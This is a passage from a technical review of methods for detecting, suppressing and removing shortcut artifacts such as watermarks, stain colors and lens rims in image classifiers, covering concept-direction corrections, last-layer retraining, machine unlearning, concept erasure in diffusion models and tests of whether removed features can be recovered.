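This share can be above zero even when the network ignores the artifact. If a watermark covers 8% of a picture and the relevance is spread evenly, the watermark's region gets 8% of the relevance. The region may also contain part of the object. For a stain color or a change in brightness, the region is the whole picture, so the share is always 100%. Delzer and Bender add that heatmaps of individual pictures can look valid even when the network relies on a shortcut, because many pictures don't contain the artifact.

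Other scores use the concept direction v. Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) computes the derivative of the class score along v for each picture with the artifact, and reports the share of pictures where this derivative is positive. A value of 0.5 is supposed to mean no consistent effect. TCAV ignores the size of the derivative, so large effects in both directions can give 0.5 and a tiny effect in one direction can give 1. Dreyer and colleagues therefore also report the derivative's average size. In one of their networks, a repair left TCAV at 0.76 while the average size fell from 8.19 to 0.11.

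Both numbers are hard to interpret after P-ClArC. The projection fixes the component along v, so a derivative taken through it must be zero. Dreyer and colleagues report values well above zero, so they presumably took the derivative above the projection. A derivative taken there measures how the head would respond to a signal along v, although the projection blocks any such signal.

### An artifact that two networks encode and one uses

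In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) studied an artifact in networks that relied on it to different degrees. They pasted the dark rim of a microscope lens onto photographs of melanomas in ISIC2019 and trained ten VGG-16 networks. The first network's training set had the rim on 0% of the melanoma photographs, the second's on 10%, and so on up to 90%. The rim never appeared on training photographs of other diagnoses.

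Their method, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. It first looks for combinations of concepts that vary together with combinations of units. Within each combination, it starts with the concept that has the largest weight and credits each later concept only with the additional variation it explains. The shares of all concepts and the unexplained remainder add up to 100%.

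In the early layers, the lens explained part of the variation both in the network trained without it and in one trained with it on 40% of melanomas, because it was visible in the test pictures. Its share of the variation faded over the last few layers of the first network but stayed large up to the class scores in the second.

Across the ten networks, the lens's share of the variation that the listed concepts explain at the output rose from about 0% to 43%. For example, its share would be 43% if the lens explained 20% of all variation and the other concepts explained 26.5%.

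To check the trend against accuracy, Rane and colleagues tested each network on pictures with the lens as common as in its training data and again on pictures without it. The difference in balanced accuracy, which weights all diagnoses equally, grew from 0.2 to 7.0 points. Only melanoma pictures differed between the two tests, so with nine diagnoses, a difference of 7 points means that accuracy on melanomas differed by about 60 points.

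A linear probe gave misleading results for the clean network. When the researchers made the lens more common among the melanomas in the test pictures, the probe's share for the lens rose to as much as 12%, although the network had not changed. ICON's share stayed below 1% in the last two layers. The probe could partly detect the lens by detecting melanoma, which is the confusion described earlier for strong probes.

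ICON has the opposite weakness. It attributes variation shared by two concepts to the stronger one, so it can miss slight reliance on an artifact that nearly always goes with a diagnosis. It also assumes that the network encodes concepts linearly. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming its results with other tests, as they did for a network that detected binge drinking from brain scans. After ICON indicated that the network used sex as a shortcut, they retrained it on data where sex and drinking were unrelated, and its accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3%.

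### Retraining only the last layer

If a network encodes both the artifact and the valid features, a developer might change only how the last layer weighs them. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson proposed this as deep feature reweighting (DFR), arguing that ordinary training already learns the valid features well enough and that the shortcut lies mostly in the last layer's weights. DFR freezes the earlier layers and fits a new last layer on a small set with the same number of pictures from each combination of class and artifact. A probe below the last layer therefore detects the artifact exactly as well as before, as it does after the single-weight edit by Hakemi and colleagues.

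Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested the claim in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, using a ResNet50 on Waterbirds and on skin lesions. In the skin data, nearly half of the benign training pictures show a colored patch on the skin, but none of the malignant ones do. They pasted patches onto malignant pictures to fill this missing group in the retraining and test sets.

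| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbird on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Benign with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Benign without patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Malignant with patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Malignant without patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |

The results on Waterbirds support the original claim. The gap between backgrounds shrank from 13.1 to 4.2 points for landbirds and from 23.7 to 2.5 points for waterbirds, so the classifier lost most of its reliance on the background, even though its encoding of the background stayed the same.

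The skin results are less convincing. Le and colleagues report a 21-point rise in accuracy for the group that was worst before retraining. But benign lesions without a patch then became the worst group, so worst-group accuracy as usually defined rose by only 13 points. The gap between pictures with and without a patch also grew, to 18.1 points for benign lesions and 12.8 for malignant ones.

After retraining, the classifier was more accurate on images with patches than on images without them, in both classes. A simple rule that patches mean "benign" can't explain this. One possible reason is that the patches on benign images were real and those on malignant images were pasted on, in both the retraining and test sets. The new last layer could have learned to tell the two kinds apart. Balancing how often patches appear in each class doesn't stop a classifier from using them if their appearance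 still reveals the class.

Le and colleagues used activation maps, which show where in a picture the features behind the prediction are active, to check whether the classifier still relied on the artifact. In the skin network, retraining had set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, and some of the discarded neurons responded mainly to patches. But some of the remaining neurons responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. Reweighting can change how much such a neuron contributes to the prediction, but not what it responds to. The researchers caution that the maps may be inaccurate.

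A new last layer can also fail because earlier layers have dropped useful information. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) trained the new classifier on features selected from all layers of a ResNet-50. Compared with DFR, this raised worst-group accuracy from 86.0% to 88.6% on CelebA and from 67.3% to 69.7% on HAM10000, another skin-lesion dataset, but lowered it from 92.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds. The gain on HAM10000 is about as large as the variation between training runs, so only the CelebA result clearly supports using features from earlier layers.

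### What remains after projection

Dreyer and colleagues compared P-ClArC with a method that changes the head. *Right Reason ClArC* (RR-ClArC) freezes the layers up to the one where v was computed and fine-tunes the rest with an extra term in the training loss:

(∇s(h) · v)²

The term is the square of the derivative that TCAV uses. It penalizes the head whenever a small step along v would change its score.

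The tests of both methods used three artifacts, each added to one class in training: extra brightness in hand X-rays, a message hidden in the last bits of the pixel values of skin images, and a timestamp on ImageNet photographs. The table gives accuracy on clean test images, then accuracy when every test image has the artifact.

| Artifact | Network | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
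| Brightness | VGG-16 | 78.8% / 49.8% | 78.9% / 77.4% | 78.8% / 77.7% |
| | ResNet-18 | 75.1% / 46.3% | 75.0% / 70.7% | 71.1% / 74.2% |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 78.2% / 44.3% | 65.2% / 35.1% | 77.6% / 70.3% |
| Hidden message | VGG-16 | 76.2% / 34.9% | 75.1% / 49.0% | 74.3% / 57.0% |
| | ResNet-18 | 81.8% / 56.8% | 60.8% / 59.9% | 78.5% / 71.2% |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 84.2% / 62.9% | 19.7% / 29.6% | 78.7% / 75.6% |
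| Timestamp | VGG-16 | 68.7% / 43.5% | 68.3% / 62.6% | 68.5% / 62.6% |
| | ResNet-18 | 66.7% / 52.9% | 67.0% / 61.7% | 66.5% / 64.0% |
| | EfficientNet-B0 | 73.9% / 53.2% | 74.1% / 54.6% | 73.9% / 70.8% |

P-ClArC worked best against brightness in VGG-16, where it reduced the gap from 29.0 points to 1.5. With the timestamp, it left gaps of 5.7 points in VGG-16 and 5.3 in ResNet-18, and barely reduced the gap in EfficientNet-B0. For the hidden message in ResNet-18, the gap fell from 25.0 points to 0.9, but mostly because accuracy on clean pictures fell by 21 points. Accuracy with the message rose by only 3 points.

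The classifier can still rely on the artifact after projection because v is an average, and the artifact shifts each picture's activation in a different direction. Bareeva and colleagues measured the cosine between a pattern-based CAV and the shifts of individual pictures in ResNet18. It averaged 0.82 for the green box and 0.62 for light reflections pasted onto skin pictures, even though they computed the CAVs from paired pictures. A shift with a cosine of 0.62 keeps 78% of its length after projection, and what is left can still affect the head's output.

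RR-ClArC had higher accuracy than P-ClArC on pictures with the artifact in eight of the nine cases and tied in the ninth. It still left a 17.3-point gap for the hidden message in VGG-16. The penalty covers small steps along v from the training activations, while a real artifact may cause a large shift that is partly in other directions.

A smaller accuracy gap does not always come with less relevance on the artifact in the heatmaps. In ResNet-18, P-ClArC reduced the accuracy gap from 13.8 points to 5.3, but the share of relevance on the timestamp was 13.4% before the correction and 13.5% after it. RR-ClArC lowered the share to 10.1%.

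Bareeva and colleagues tried to limit the harm to clean pictures with R-ClArC, a *reactive* version of P-ClArC that runs the projection only if the network predicts a class associated with the artifact, if a detector finds the artifact in the picture, or if both are true. On skin pictures with a pasted reflection, plain P-ClArC lowered the share of relevance on the reflection from 46.3% to 21.1% in VGG16, but only from 23.9% to 19.0% in ResNet18 and from 22.2% to 19.4% in EfficientNet-B0. With the predicted-class condition, the shares were 27.2%, 19.1% and 18.5%, respectively.

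The reactive version left about as much relevance on the reflection as plain P-ClArC in two networks. It left more in the third, where the projection probably did not always run when it should have. It did better on clean pictures, where it kept ResNet18's accuracy at 83.3% while plain P-ClArC reduced it to 61.0%. Bareeva and colleagues conclude that suppressing one direction may not be enough to remove an artifact's relevance.

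### Repairs with very few exceptions to learn from

Delzer and Bender tested P-ClArC in 2026 under conditions meant to resemble medical practice. They trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch on five two-class datasets. The artifacts were the brightness of the background behind a small square, the opacity of a watermark on faces labeled as smiling or not, sex in a hair-color task, a hospital's stain color in Camelyon17 (breast cancer tissue images), and the size of ovarian follicles in a maturity task.

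Except for the follicles, each training set and its validation set had 1,000 pictures in total. In the symmetric version, the artifact matched the class in 98% of the pictures. In the asymmetric version, the artifact was split 50/50 in one class and 98/2 in the other. The smallest groups had 8 training pictures and 2 validation pictures.

The table gives average-group accuracy, the mean over the four groups, followed by worst-group accuracy. *Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) uses a generative model to alter training pictures until the network's prediction changes. A second network, trained on balanced data, stands in for a human expert and labels the altered pictures. The first network then trains on the ones it misclassified.

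| Dataset | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | DFR | GroupDRO | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Watermark, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
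| Watermark, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Hair color, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Hair color, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Stain color, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
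| Stain color, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

Of the methods based on concept directions or counterfactual pictures, only P-ClArC raised both figures in all nine settings. It raised average-group accuracy by a mean of 10.6 points, less than RR-ClArC (14.3) and CFKD (19.4). Delzer and Bender also fine-tuned the layers above the projection, so P-ClArC's gains don't come from projection alone.

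The watermark results show that much of the reliance remained. In the asymmetric version, the four group accuracies after P-ClArC average 65.6%, and the lowest is 14.3%. The other group in the same class must have an accuracy of at least 48%, because neither group in the other class can exceed 100%. The watermark's opacity therefore still changed accuracy within that class by at least 34 points. In the symmetric version, the same calculation gives a minimum of 8 points. It gives no minimum for the symmetric stain-color data, so the average and lowest accuracies alone can't show whether the network still used the stain.

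The choice of settings also limited P-ClArC. Delzer and Bender picked the layer and type of CAV by validation accuracy, which depended heavily on two pictures per small group. On the asymmetric hair-color data, projecting after the first layer did best on the validation set, but projecting after the sixth did best on the test set. On the follicles, validation accuracy led them to choose a CAV from a support vector machine, which scored 76.6%. A pattern-based CAV with otherwise identical settings would have scored 81.1%.

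The test was unusually hard for DFR. Kirichenko and colleagues recommend fitting the last layer on images the network hasn't seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training images so that every method had the same data. In most cases the network already classified all 32 of these images correctly, which left DFR almost no error to learn from. On the follicles, where DFR had 372 images and the network still misclassified some of them, DFR came second in average-group accuracy.

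### When leftover information is harmless

A developer can argue that artifact information does no harm if nothing uses it. Rane and colleagues' clean network supports this argument, since it encoded the lens in its early layers but ICON detected almost no lens information at the output. The argument holds for a particular classifier if paired pictures get the same output, the layers that use the activations stay fixed, future pictures resemble the tested ones, and nobody uses the activations for anything else.

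The layers often don't stay fixed, because a hospital may adapt a classifier to its own patients or attach a new last layer for another diagnosis. DFR depends on how easily a new last layer can pick up features that the old one neglected. A new layer trained on skewed data can pick up the artifact in the same way. In the hair-color experiment by Deng and colleagues, such a layer cut worst-group accuracy by more than half.

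New pictures can also reveal a dependence that the test pictures did not. Suppose a unit in the head outputs ReLU(6a − 5), where a is the opacity of a watermark between 0 and 1. The unit outputs 0 for every watermark with an opacity below 0.83. A developer who tests only half-transparent watermarks would find no dependence, but a fully opaque one makes the unit output 1.

Several class scores in one classifier can depend on the same activations. Dreyer and colleagues applied RR-ClArC only to the score for "tench", a fish whose training pictures had the timestamp. Other classes, such as "digital clock", could still use features related to timestamps, and their accuracy hardly changed. P-ClArC lowered their accuracy in VGG-16 because it removes the artifact direction for every class. A separate search tool that finds similar cases by comparing activations could return pictures from the same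 scanner, even if the watermark doesn't affect the diagnosis.

Some repairs work only if the artifact remains detectable in the network's activations. For example, R-ClArC can be set to run only when the artifact is detected there, in which case erasing the artifact before the detection step would prevent the repair from running.

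## Hidden or gone: suppressing and removing a learned feature

A classifier's output can stop responding to a watermark even though earlier layers still compute the signal, because a later layer can block it. *Suppression* means that the output no longer shows a feature, but a probe could still recover it from inside the network. *Removal* means that no probe in a stated class could recover the feature at a stated layer, even after a stated amount of retraining.

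Much of the evidence on the difference between suppressing and removing a feature comes from *machine unlearning*, which tries to make a trained network forget part of its training data without retraining it from scratch. In image classifiers, the target is usually a whole class, such as birds, so the results apply to watermarks only by analogy.

### Two features on one axis

Samanta and colleagues studied suppression in a network small enough to trace every feature's contribution. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reproduce it. The input x has 16 entries, one for each feature. A feature is present with probability 0.1, at a strength between 0.2 and 1, and its entry is zero otherwise. The network computes

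h = Ex and x̂ = ReLU(Uh + b)

where h has only four entries, so the features have to share directions. In the main experiment, the researchers placed two features, A and B, at opposite ends of one axis. If e is B's direction, the pair contributes e(x_B − x_A) to h. The output for B can read one side of the axis and the output for A the other, with the ReLU cutting off whichever side doesn't apply.

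This arrangement works only while A and B rarely occur together. All else equal, an input with A at 0.3 gives the same h as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3. Some information about B is therefore missing before anyone suppresses B.

Training can produce such pairs by itself. Samanta and colleagues let 1,200 autoencoders learn their own directions. A and B ended up nearly opposite, with a cosine below −0.9, in 13 of the 240 runs where they occurred independently and in 116 of the 240 where they never occurred together. (Keeping them apart also made each feature slightly rarer, which may have contributed.)

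A shared axis is a problem for linear edits. Let u and v be the directions of A and B, both of length one, with cosine ρ. Projecting out v leaves A's direction with a length of √(1 − ρ²), which is 44% at ρ = −0.9 and nothing at ρ = −1. A different linear map P could remove B and leave A intact, with Pv = 0 and Pu = u, but it has to magnify something else. To see this, write u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²)s, where s has length one and lies at right angles to v. Since Pv is zero, Pu equals √(1 − ρ²)Ps. This must have length one, so Ps has length

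1/√(1 − ρ²)

The map therefore magnifies any noise along s by a factor of 1.15 at ρ = −0.5, 2.3 at −0.9 and 7.1 at −0.99, and no such map exists at ρ = −1.

In 30 autoencoders with A and B exactly opposite, projecting out B's direction and applying LEACE both reduced detection of B to chance. But the mean squared error for A rose from 0.020 to 0.046 with projection and 0.044 with LEACE. Always outputting zero for A would give an error of about 0.041, so the output for A was useless. LEACE's guarantee still held because it doesn't cover other features. If a watermark shares an axis with a class feature, projecting out the watermark could damage that feature in the same way.

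A nonlinear output can suppress B without reducing accuracy on A. The researchers froze the encoder E and trained the rest of the network to reproduce its input while penalizing the square of B's output. The error for A stayed at 0.020.

The penalty favors a small output, which a network can produce without removing the feature. When B has strength t, the loss on its output y is (y − t)²/16 + y², which is smallest at y = t/17. A network could reach that minimum by making B's output 17 times smaller, without changing how it ranks the inputs. In practice, training went further and pushed most of B's outputs to zero.

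### Restoring one bias

Samanta and colleagues measured detection by AUROC, where chance is 0.5. After suppression, the average over 100 networks was 0.505. The researchers then reset a single number in each network, B's output bias, to its saved value from before suppression, and the AUROC rose to 0.815. At a threshold that flagged about 1% of inputs without B, the output now flagged 35.5% of inputs with B, up from 1.0% before the reset.

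Restoring the bias did not fully recover detection, which was already imperfect in the original networks. In the set of 30 networks, the AUROC was 0.853 before suppression, 0.504 after it and 0.820 with the bias restored.

The bias had hidden scores that were still in the right order, as in the earlier example of ReLU(s + b). Suppose the score for B before the ReLU is 0.5(x_B − x_A) − 1, and the bias was 0 before suppression:

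| Input | Score | Suppressed output | Output with bias 0 | Absolute value of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B at 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Neither | −1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| A at 0.8 | −1.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |

In the last column, replacing the ReLU with an absolute value raises the output on an input with B from 0 to 0.6, more than restoring the bias does. This only looks like recovery, because the output rises even more for an empty input, and most of all for A. The same thing happened in all 100 real networks, where every input with only A got a higher output for B than every input with only B. On ordinary mixed inputs, the AUROC was 0.159.

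Reversing the sign of the patched output would turn 0.159 into 0.841, so the output does carry information about B. But it still fails as a detector of B, because it is highest when B is absent. A developer who tested only inputs containing B would have seen the output rise and concluded that the feature had been recovered.

Restoring a bias has limits too. Samanta and colleagues point out that the frozen encoder guaranteed that h still contained B. When they added a middle layer that could change during suppression, restoring the bias raised the AUROC only to 0.538, compared with 0.787 originally. Restoring B's output weights as well raised it to 0.688.

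Another version replaced the ReLU with GELU, a smooth function that doesn't cut negative values off at zero. Suppression then shrank B's typical output from 0.136 to 0.007, but the AUROC was still 0.851. The tiny outputs were still in almost the same order, so no recovery was necessary.

### When the encoder can change

Suppression had a greater effect when the encoder was trained along with the rest of the network, and by these tests it removed B. B's direction shrank from a length of 0.200 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias gave an AUROC of 0.501. The score of a linear probe of h fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

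Gradient-boosted trees, a stronger probe that adds up many small decision trees, still found the artifact information after suppression, scoring 0.722 compared with 0.931 before. But the remaining trace was fragile. Adding noise at 10% of the original size of h lowered the trees' score to 0.502, whereas before suppression the same noise lowered it only from 0.931 to 0.915.

The trees probably relied on a quirk of the artificial data. About 21% of the inputs contain none of the other 15 features. For these, h is exactly zero without B and very slightly different from zero with it, and a tree can split on a difference of any size. A reader that recognized only these cases would have an AUROC of 0.68. When an image classifier processes a photograph, a layer's other signals are almost never all exactly zero, so a trace this faint would be much harder to find.

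The penalty on B's output was not needed to shrink B's direction. Samanta and colleagues started from suppressed networks, unfroze the encoder and trained only the other 15 outputs. The length of B's direction fell to 0.0025. It stayed at 0.200 when they set B to zero in every training input, and fell only to 0.176 when they trained B's output alone.

The likely cause is interference. B is independent of the other features, so its contribution to h acts as noise in their outputs. If v is B's direction, σ² is B's variance and U is the weight matrix of the other outputs, this noise increases a linear decoder's loss in proportion to σ²|Uv|². Training reduces this term by shrinking v. The term is zero if v lies in the null space of U, where it doesn't affect the other outputs, and this is easier to achieve when h has more spare dimensions.

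Using an artifact such as a watermark lowers the loss on the original training data. But if the network is trained further on pictures where watermark and class are independent, interference might weaken the learned watermark feature.

### Language models trained to ignore a bias

Suppressing a shortcut during training can even make it easier to read from the model's internal representations. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found this in versions of BERT that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often rely on shared words, and answer "follows" when the second sentence just repeats part of the first. To discourage this, researchers train a weak model that picks up the shortcut, then train the main model to focus on examples where the shortcut helps less.

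Mendelson and Belinkov used the description length introduced earlier to measure how easily a linear probe could read the shortcut. Their compression score is the number of bits needed to send the labels without the activations, divided by the number needed with them, so a higher score means the shortcut is easier to read.

On the MNLI dataset, an ordinary model had a compression score of 3.2 for whether the second sentence was a subsequence of the first. The most robust debiased model scored 4.7, which means this shortcut was easier to read from it than from the ordinary model. Within one debiasing method, a stronger setting also made the shortcut easier to read. On test pairs where the shortcut pointed to the wrong answer, the ordinary model got 6.5% right and the most robust debiased model got 57.6% right.

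The pattern was common but not universal. Mendelson and Belinkov measured the correlation between robustness and readability for seven combinations of shortcut and dataset, each with six to eight models. It was between 0.29 and 0.76 in six combinations and −0.26 in the seventh. On another dataset, two debiased models relied less on shared words than the ordinary model and also encoded them less clearly.

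One possible explanation is that a network has to detect a shortcut to discount it, as R-ClArC has to detect an artifact before correcting for it. A network that lowers its confidence whenever two sentences share many words must somehow encode that overlap.

### Restoring forgotten classes

*Suppression or Deletion* applies a recovery test to larger image classifiers. It fine-tunes ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained on millions of pictures, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. It then uses twelve unlearning methods to make each network forget one class, birds for CIFAR-10 and gas pumps for ImageNette.

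The test uses a *sparse autoencoder*, which rewrites an activation as a long list of features and rebuilds the activation from that list. Only a few features can be active at once, 16 or 32 in this study, which makes each more likely to stand for something specific. The study used 20 features specific to birds and 40 specific to gas pumps. Switching off a class's features in the original network lowered accuracy on that class by 83 to 99 points and changed accuracy on the other classes by less than one point.

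To restore the class, the study ran the same picture through the original and the unlearned network and changed each chosen feature to

f' = f_unlearned + 10(f_original − f_unlearned)

The unlearned network's remaining layers then processed the altered activation. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten class before this intervention and the highest accuracy after intervening at any of three layers.

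| Method | How it unlearns | Birds, before / after | Gas pumps, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain | Retrains the pretrained network without the class | 0% / 99.6% | 0% / 99.0% |
| Finetune | Continues training on the other classes | 46.9% / 94.0% | 0% / 84.7% |
| AdvNegGrad | Raises the loss on the class | 0% / 100% | 0% / 82.0% |
| RandomLabel | Trains on random labels for the class | 0% / 100% | 0% / 99.8% |
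| SCRUB | Trains away from the original's answers on the class | 6.0% / 100% | 0% / 95.9% |
| SalUn | Changes only the weights that matter most for the class | 0% / 96.3% | 0% / 100% |
| L1-Sparse | Favors sparse weights while unlearning | 0% / 99.4% | 0% / 96.9% |
| UNSIR | Damages the class with noise, then repairs the rest | 0% / 86.7% | 0% / 82.3% |
| SSD | Weakens weights important to the class | 1.3% / 48.3% | 0% / 38.6% |
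| CF-K | Fine-tunes only the last layers on the other classes | 12.2% / 27.2% | 0.7% / 0.2% |
| Bad-T | Imitates an incompetent network on the class | 9.5% / 0.6% | 0.2% / 7.4% |
| EU-K | Resets the last layers and retrains them on the other classes | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

The study concludes that most methods only suppress the class, while EU-K deletes it. The formula makes both conclusions uncertain.

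If a feature has the value 2 in the original network and 0 in the unlearned one, the formula sets it to 20. The intervention can therefore add a bird signal far stronger than any the original network produced. The retrained network's output layer had never learned to answer "bird" for any picture, yet the intervention raised its accuracy on birds to 99.6%. The study plausibly attributes this to bird features left over from pretraining, but the added signal could also have been strong enough to produce the result by itself.

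The opposite error is also possible. If the unlearned network has kept a feature at its original value, the difference in the formula is zero and nothing changes. EU-K resets only the last layers. If these all come after the tested layer, that layer's activations are identical to the original ones, and the test would give 0% even though every bird feature was intact.

### Erased concepts in image generators

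A *diffusion model* turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by a text prompt. If such a model no longer draws churches on request, the prompt may have stopped steering it toward churches, or the model may have become unlikely to draw them whatever the prompt. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) calls the first mechanism guidance-based avoidance and the second destruction-based removal.

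They used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three art styles from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4, then tried several ways to bring them back. One was to search for an artificial word vector that makes the model draw the erased concept. Another was to run the first 10 of 50 steps with the unedited model and the rest with the edited one. A third was to add extra noise at each step and keep the best of several pictures. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the erased concept. The last column instead shows how often it recognized unrelated concepts when the researchers asked for them.

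| Method | Ordinary prompt | Optimized word vector | Finishing a picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
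| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

All seven methods seem to have worked when tested with ordinary prompts. UCE and ESD-x edit the weights that connect the text to the picture, and the other tests easily brought back the concepts these two methods were meant to remove, as one would expect if only the guidance had changed. Gradient ascent directly lowers the likelihood of the concept and resisted every test in the table, but it also did the most damage to unrelated concepts.

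STEREO doesn't fit neatly into either group. It resisted the word vectors and the noise, but when it finished pictures that the unedited model had begun, the concept appeared in 21.2% of them. Lu and colleagues accept that the distinction isn't absolute and recommend using several kinds of test.

In a classifier, the closest counterpart to changed guidance is a repair that edits only the head, such as the single-weight edit or deep feature reweighting.

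### When removal requires a new feature

Even if a repair removes a shortcut completely, the network may differ from one that never learned it. *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) proves that deleting a small part of the training data can make retraining favor a feature that the original network never had.

In their example, the label y is 1 or −1 and a shortcut s always reveals it. The product of two other inputs has the same sign as y in most of the data, but the opposite sign in a small group that makes up a share ε. The values in the small group are larger, so the two effects cancel and the product is useless on average. A network trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. When it is retrained without the small group, the product always has the same sign as y, so the network comes to rely on it and the shortcut's relative strength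 tends to zero.

No projection or pruning could turn the original network into the retrained one, because the original doesn't contain the product feature. Unlearning by training on random labels didn't produce that feature in the right proportion. In the long run, the ratio of the shortcut's strength to the product's approaches (1 − ε)/(2ε), where ε is the small group's share of the data. When that share is 5%, the ratio is 9.5. This result also limits deep feature reweighting, which assumes that the network has already learned the valid features through ordinary training.

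Dolgova and colleagues looked for the same problem in a small vision transformer after removing 20 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. They compared groups of 20 networks and counted an activation pattern as a feature if it recurred across a group. Retraining removed some of the original features and added others to a similar extent. None of the eight unlearning methods they tested closely reproduced the retrained networks' features on the deleted pictures.

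These differences could be completely invisible in the networks' outputs. When the researchers trained a new output layer on the remaining classes, every network had 0% accuracy on the deleted classes. A new output layer trained to recognize 102 kinds of flower reached 90.3% accuracy with the retrained network's features. With the unlearned networks' features, accuracy was 89.7% for one method, which had barely changed the network, and between 75.5% and 85.6% for the other seven.

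They also tested a case closer to an artifact by deleting blue-bordered pictures of sea animals and fish and green-bordered pictures of plants from CIFAR-100. These pictures made up 4.64% of the training data. Again, networks that scored well on standard unlearning measures could have features that differed substantially from those of the retrained networks.

### Telling recovery from injection

A developer who seems to have recovered a watermark should repeat the intervention on the same pictures without the watermark. This control revealed the problem with the absolute-value patch. *Suppression or Deletion* measures restoration only by accuracy on the forgotten class, so if that class were birds, a network that labeled every picture "bird" would score 100%.

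As with probes, the developer needs a reference network that never learned the feature. Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, made a ResNet-18 forget one class of CIFAR-10 by training it on random labels. Its accuracy on the class fell to 0%, but a linear probe trained on all ten classes still recognized 92.5% of the pictures in that class. The same kind of probe recognized 77.4% of them in a network trained from scratch without the class, because features learned from the other nine classes are enough to pick out most pictures of the tenth. So only the difference of about 15 points is evidence that unlearning left something behind.

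Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, trained ten reference networks without the forgotten class, because a single one can be unusual by chance. They compared networks by centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two networks arrange the same pictures in the same way, up to rotation and scale. On the forgotten class, pairs of reference networks scored between 0.777 and 0.836. Networks from seven unlearning methods scored between 0.017 and 0.630 against the references.

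A score outside the range doesn't prove that the class is still there. The network that scored 0.017 classified only 27.6% of the remaining classes' pictures correctly, so unlearning had damaged it badly. Yong and colleagues also stress that a score inside the range doesn't guarantee that the network has forgotten the class.

The most serious objection to recovery tests is that the intervention may put the feature into the network instead of finding it there. One way to judge this is by where the information about each picture comes from. A restored bias is the same number for every input, so the information about which inputs contain B must come from the activations. *Suppression or Deletion* instead copies in values that the original network computed from the same picture, and these values already indicate whether it shows a bird. Success shows that the later layers can respond to bird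 features, but the unlearned network may no longer compute them itself.

A fixed intervention is less reassuring in an image generator, whose task is to produce the concept. A single optimized word vector might describe a church through shapes and colors that the model can still draw, and a picture begun by the unedited model may already contain a church's outline. To rule out these possibilities, researchers would need to run the same tests on a generator that was never trained on images of churches.

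A random control is informative only if it could have succeeded. Dolgova and colleagues added features from the retrained network to unlearned ones, which recovered most of the lost accuracy on flowers, while random features did not. But the random features were weighted sums of the unlearned network's own activations, which a linear output layer could already compute. The retrained network's features added information from another network. Random features taken from the retrained network would be a fairer comparison.

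For a watermark, a developer can avoid most of these problems by making one fixed change to the repaired network, such as a new bias, and testing it on pairs of pictures with and without the watermark. The developer should also run the same search for a change on several networks that never trained on the watermark. If the change makes the repaired network separate the pairs better than any of those networks can, the repair hid something the network had learned in training. If it doesn't, a different change may still restore the network's response to the watermark.

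## Why reliance can return under further fine-tuning

When a hospital fine-tunes a repaired classifier on its own images, the classifier can start relying on the shortcut again.

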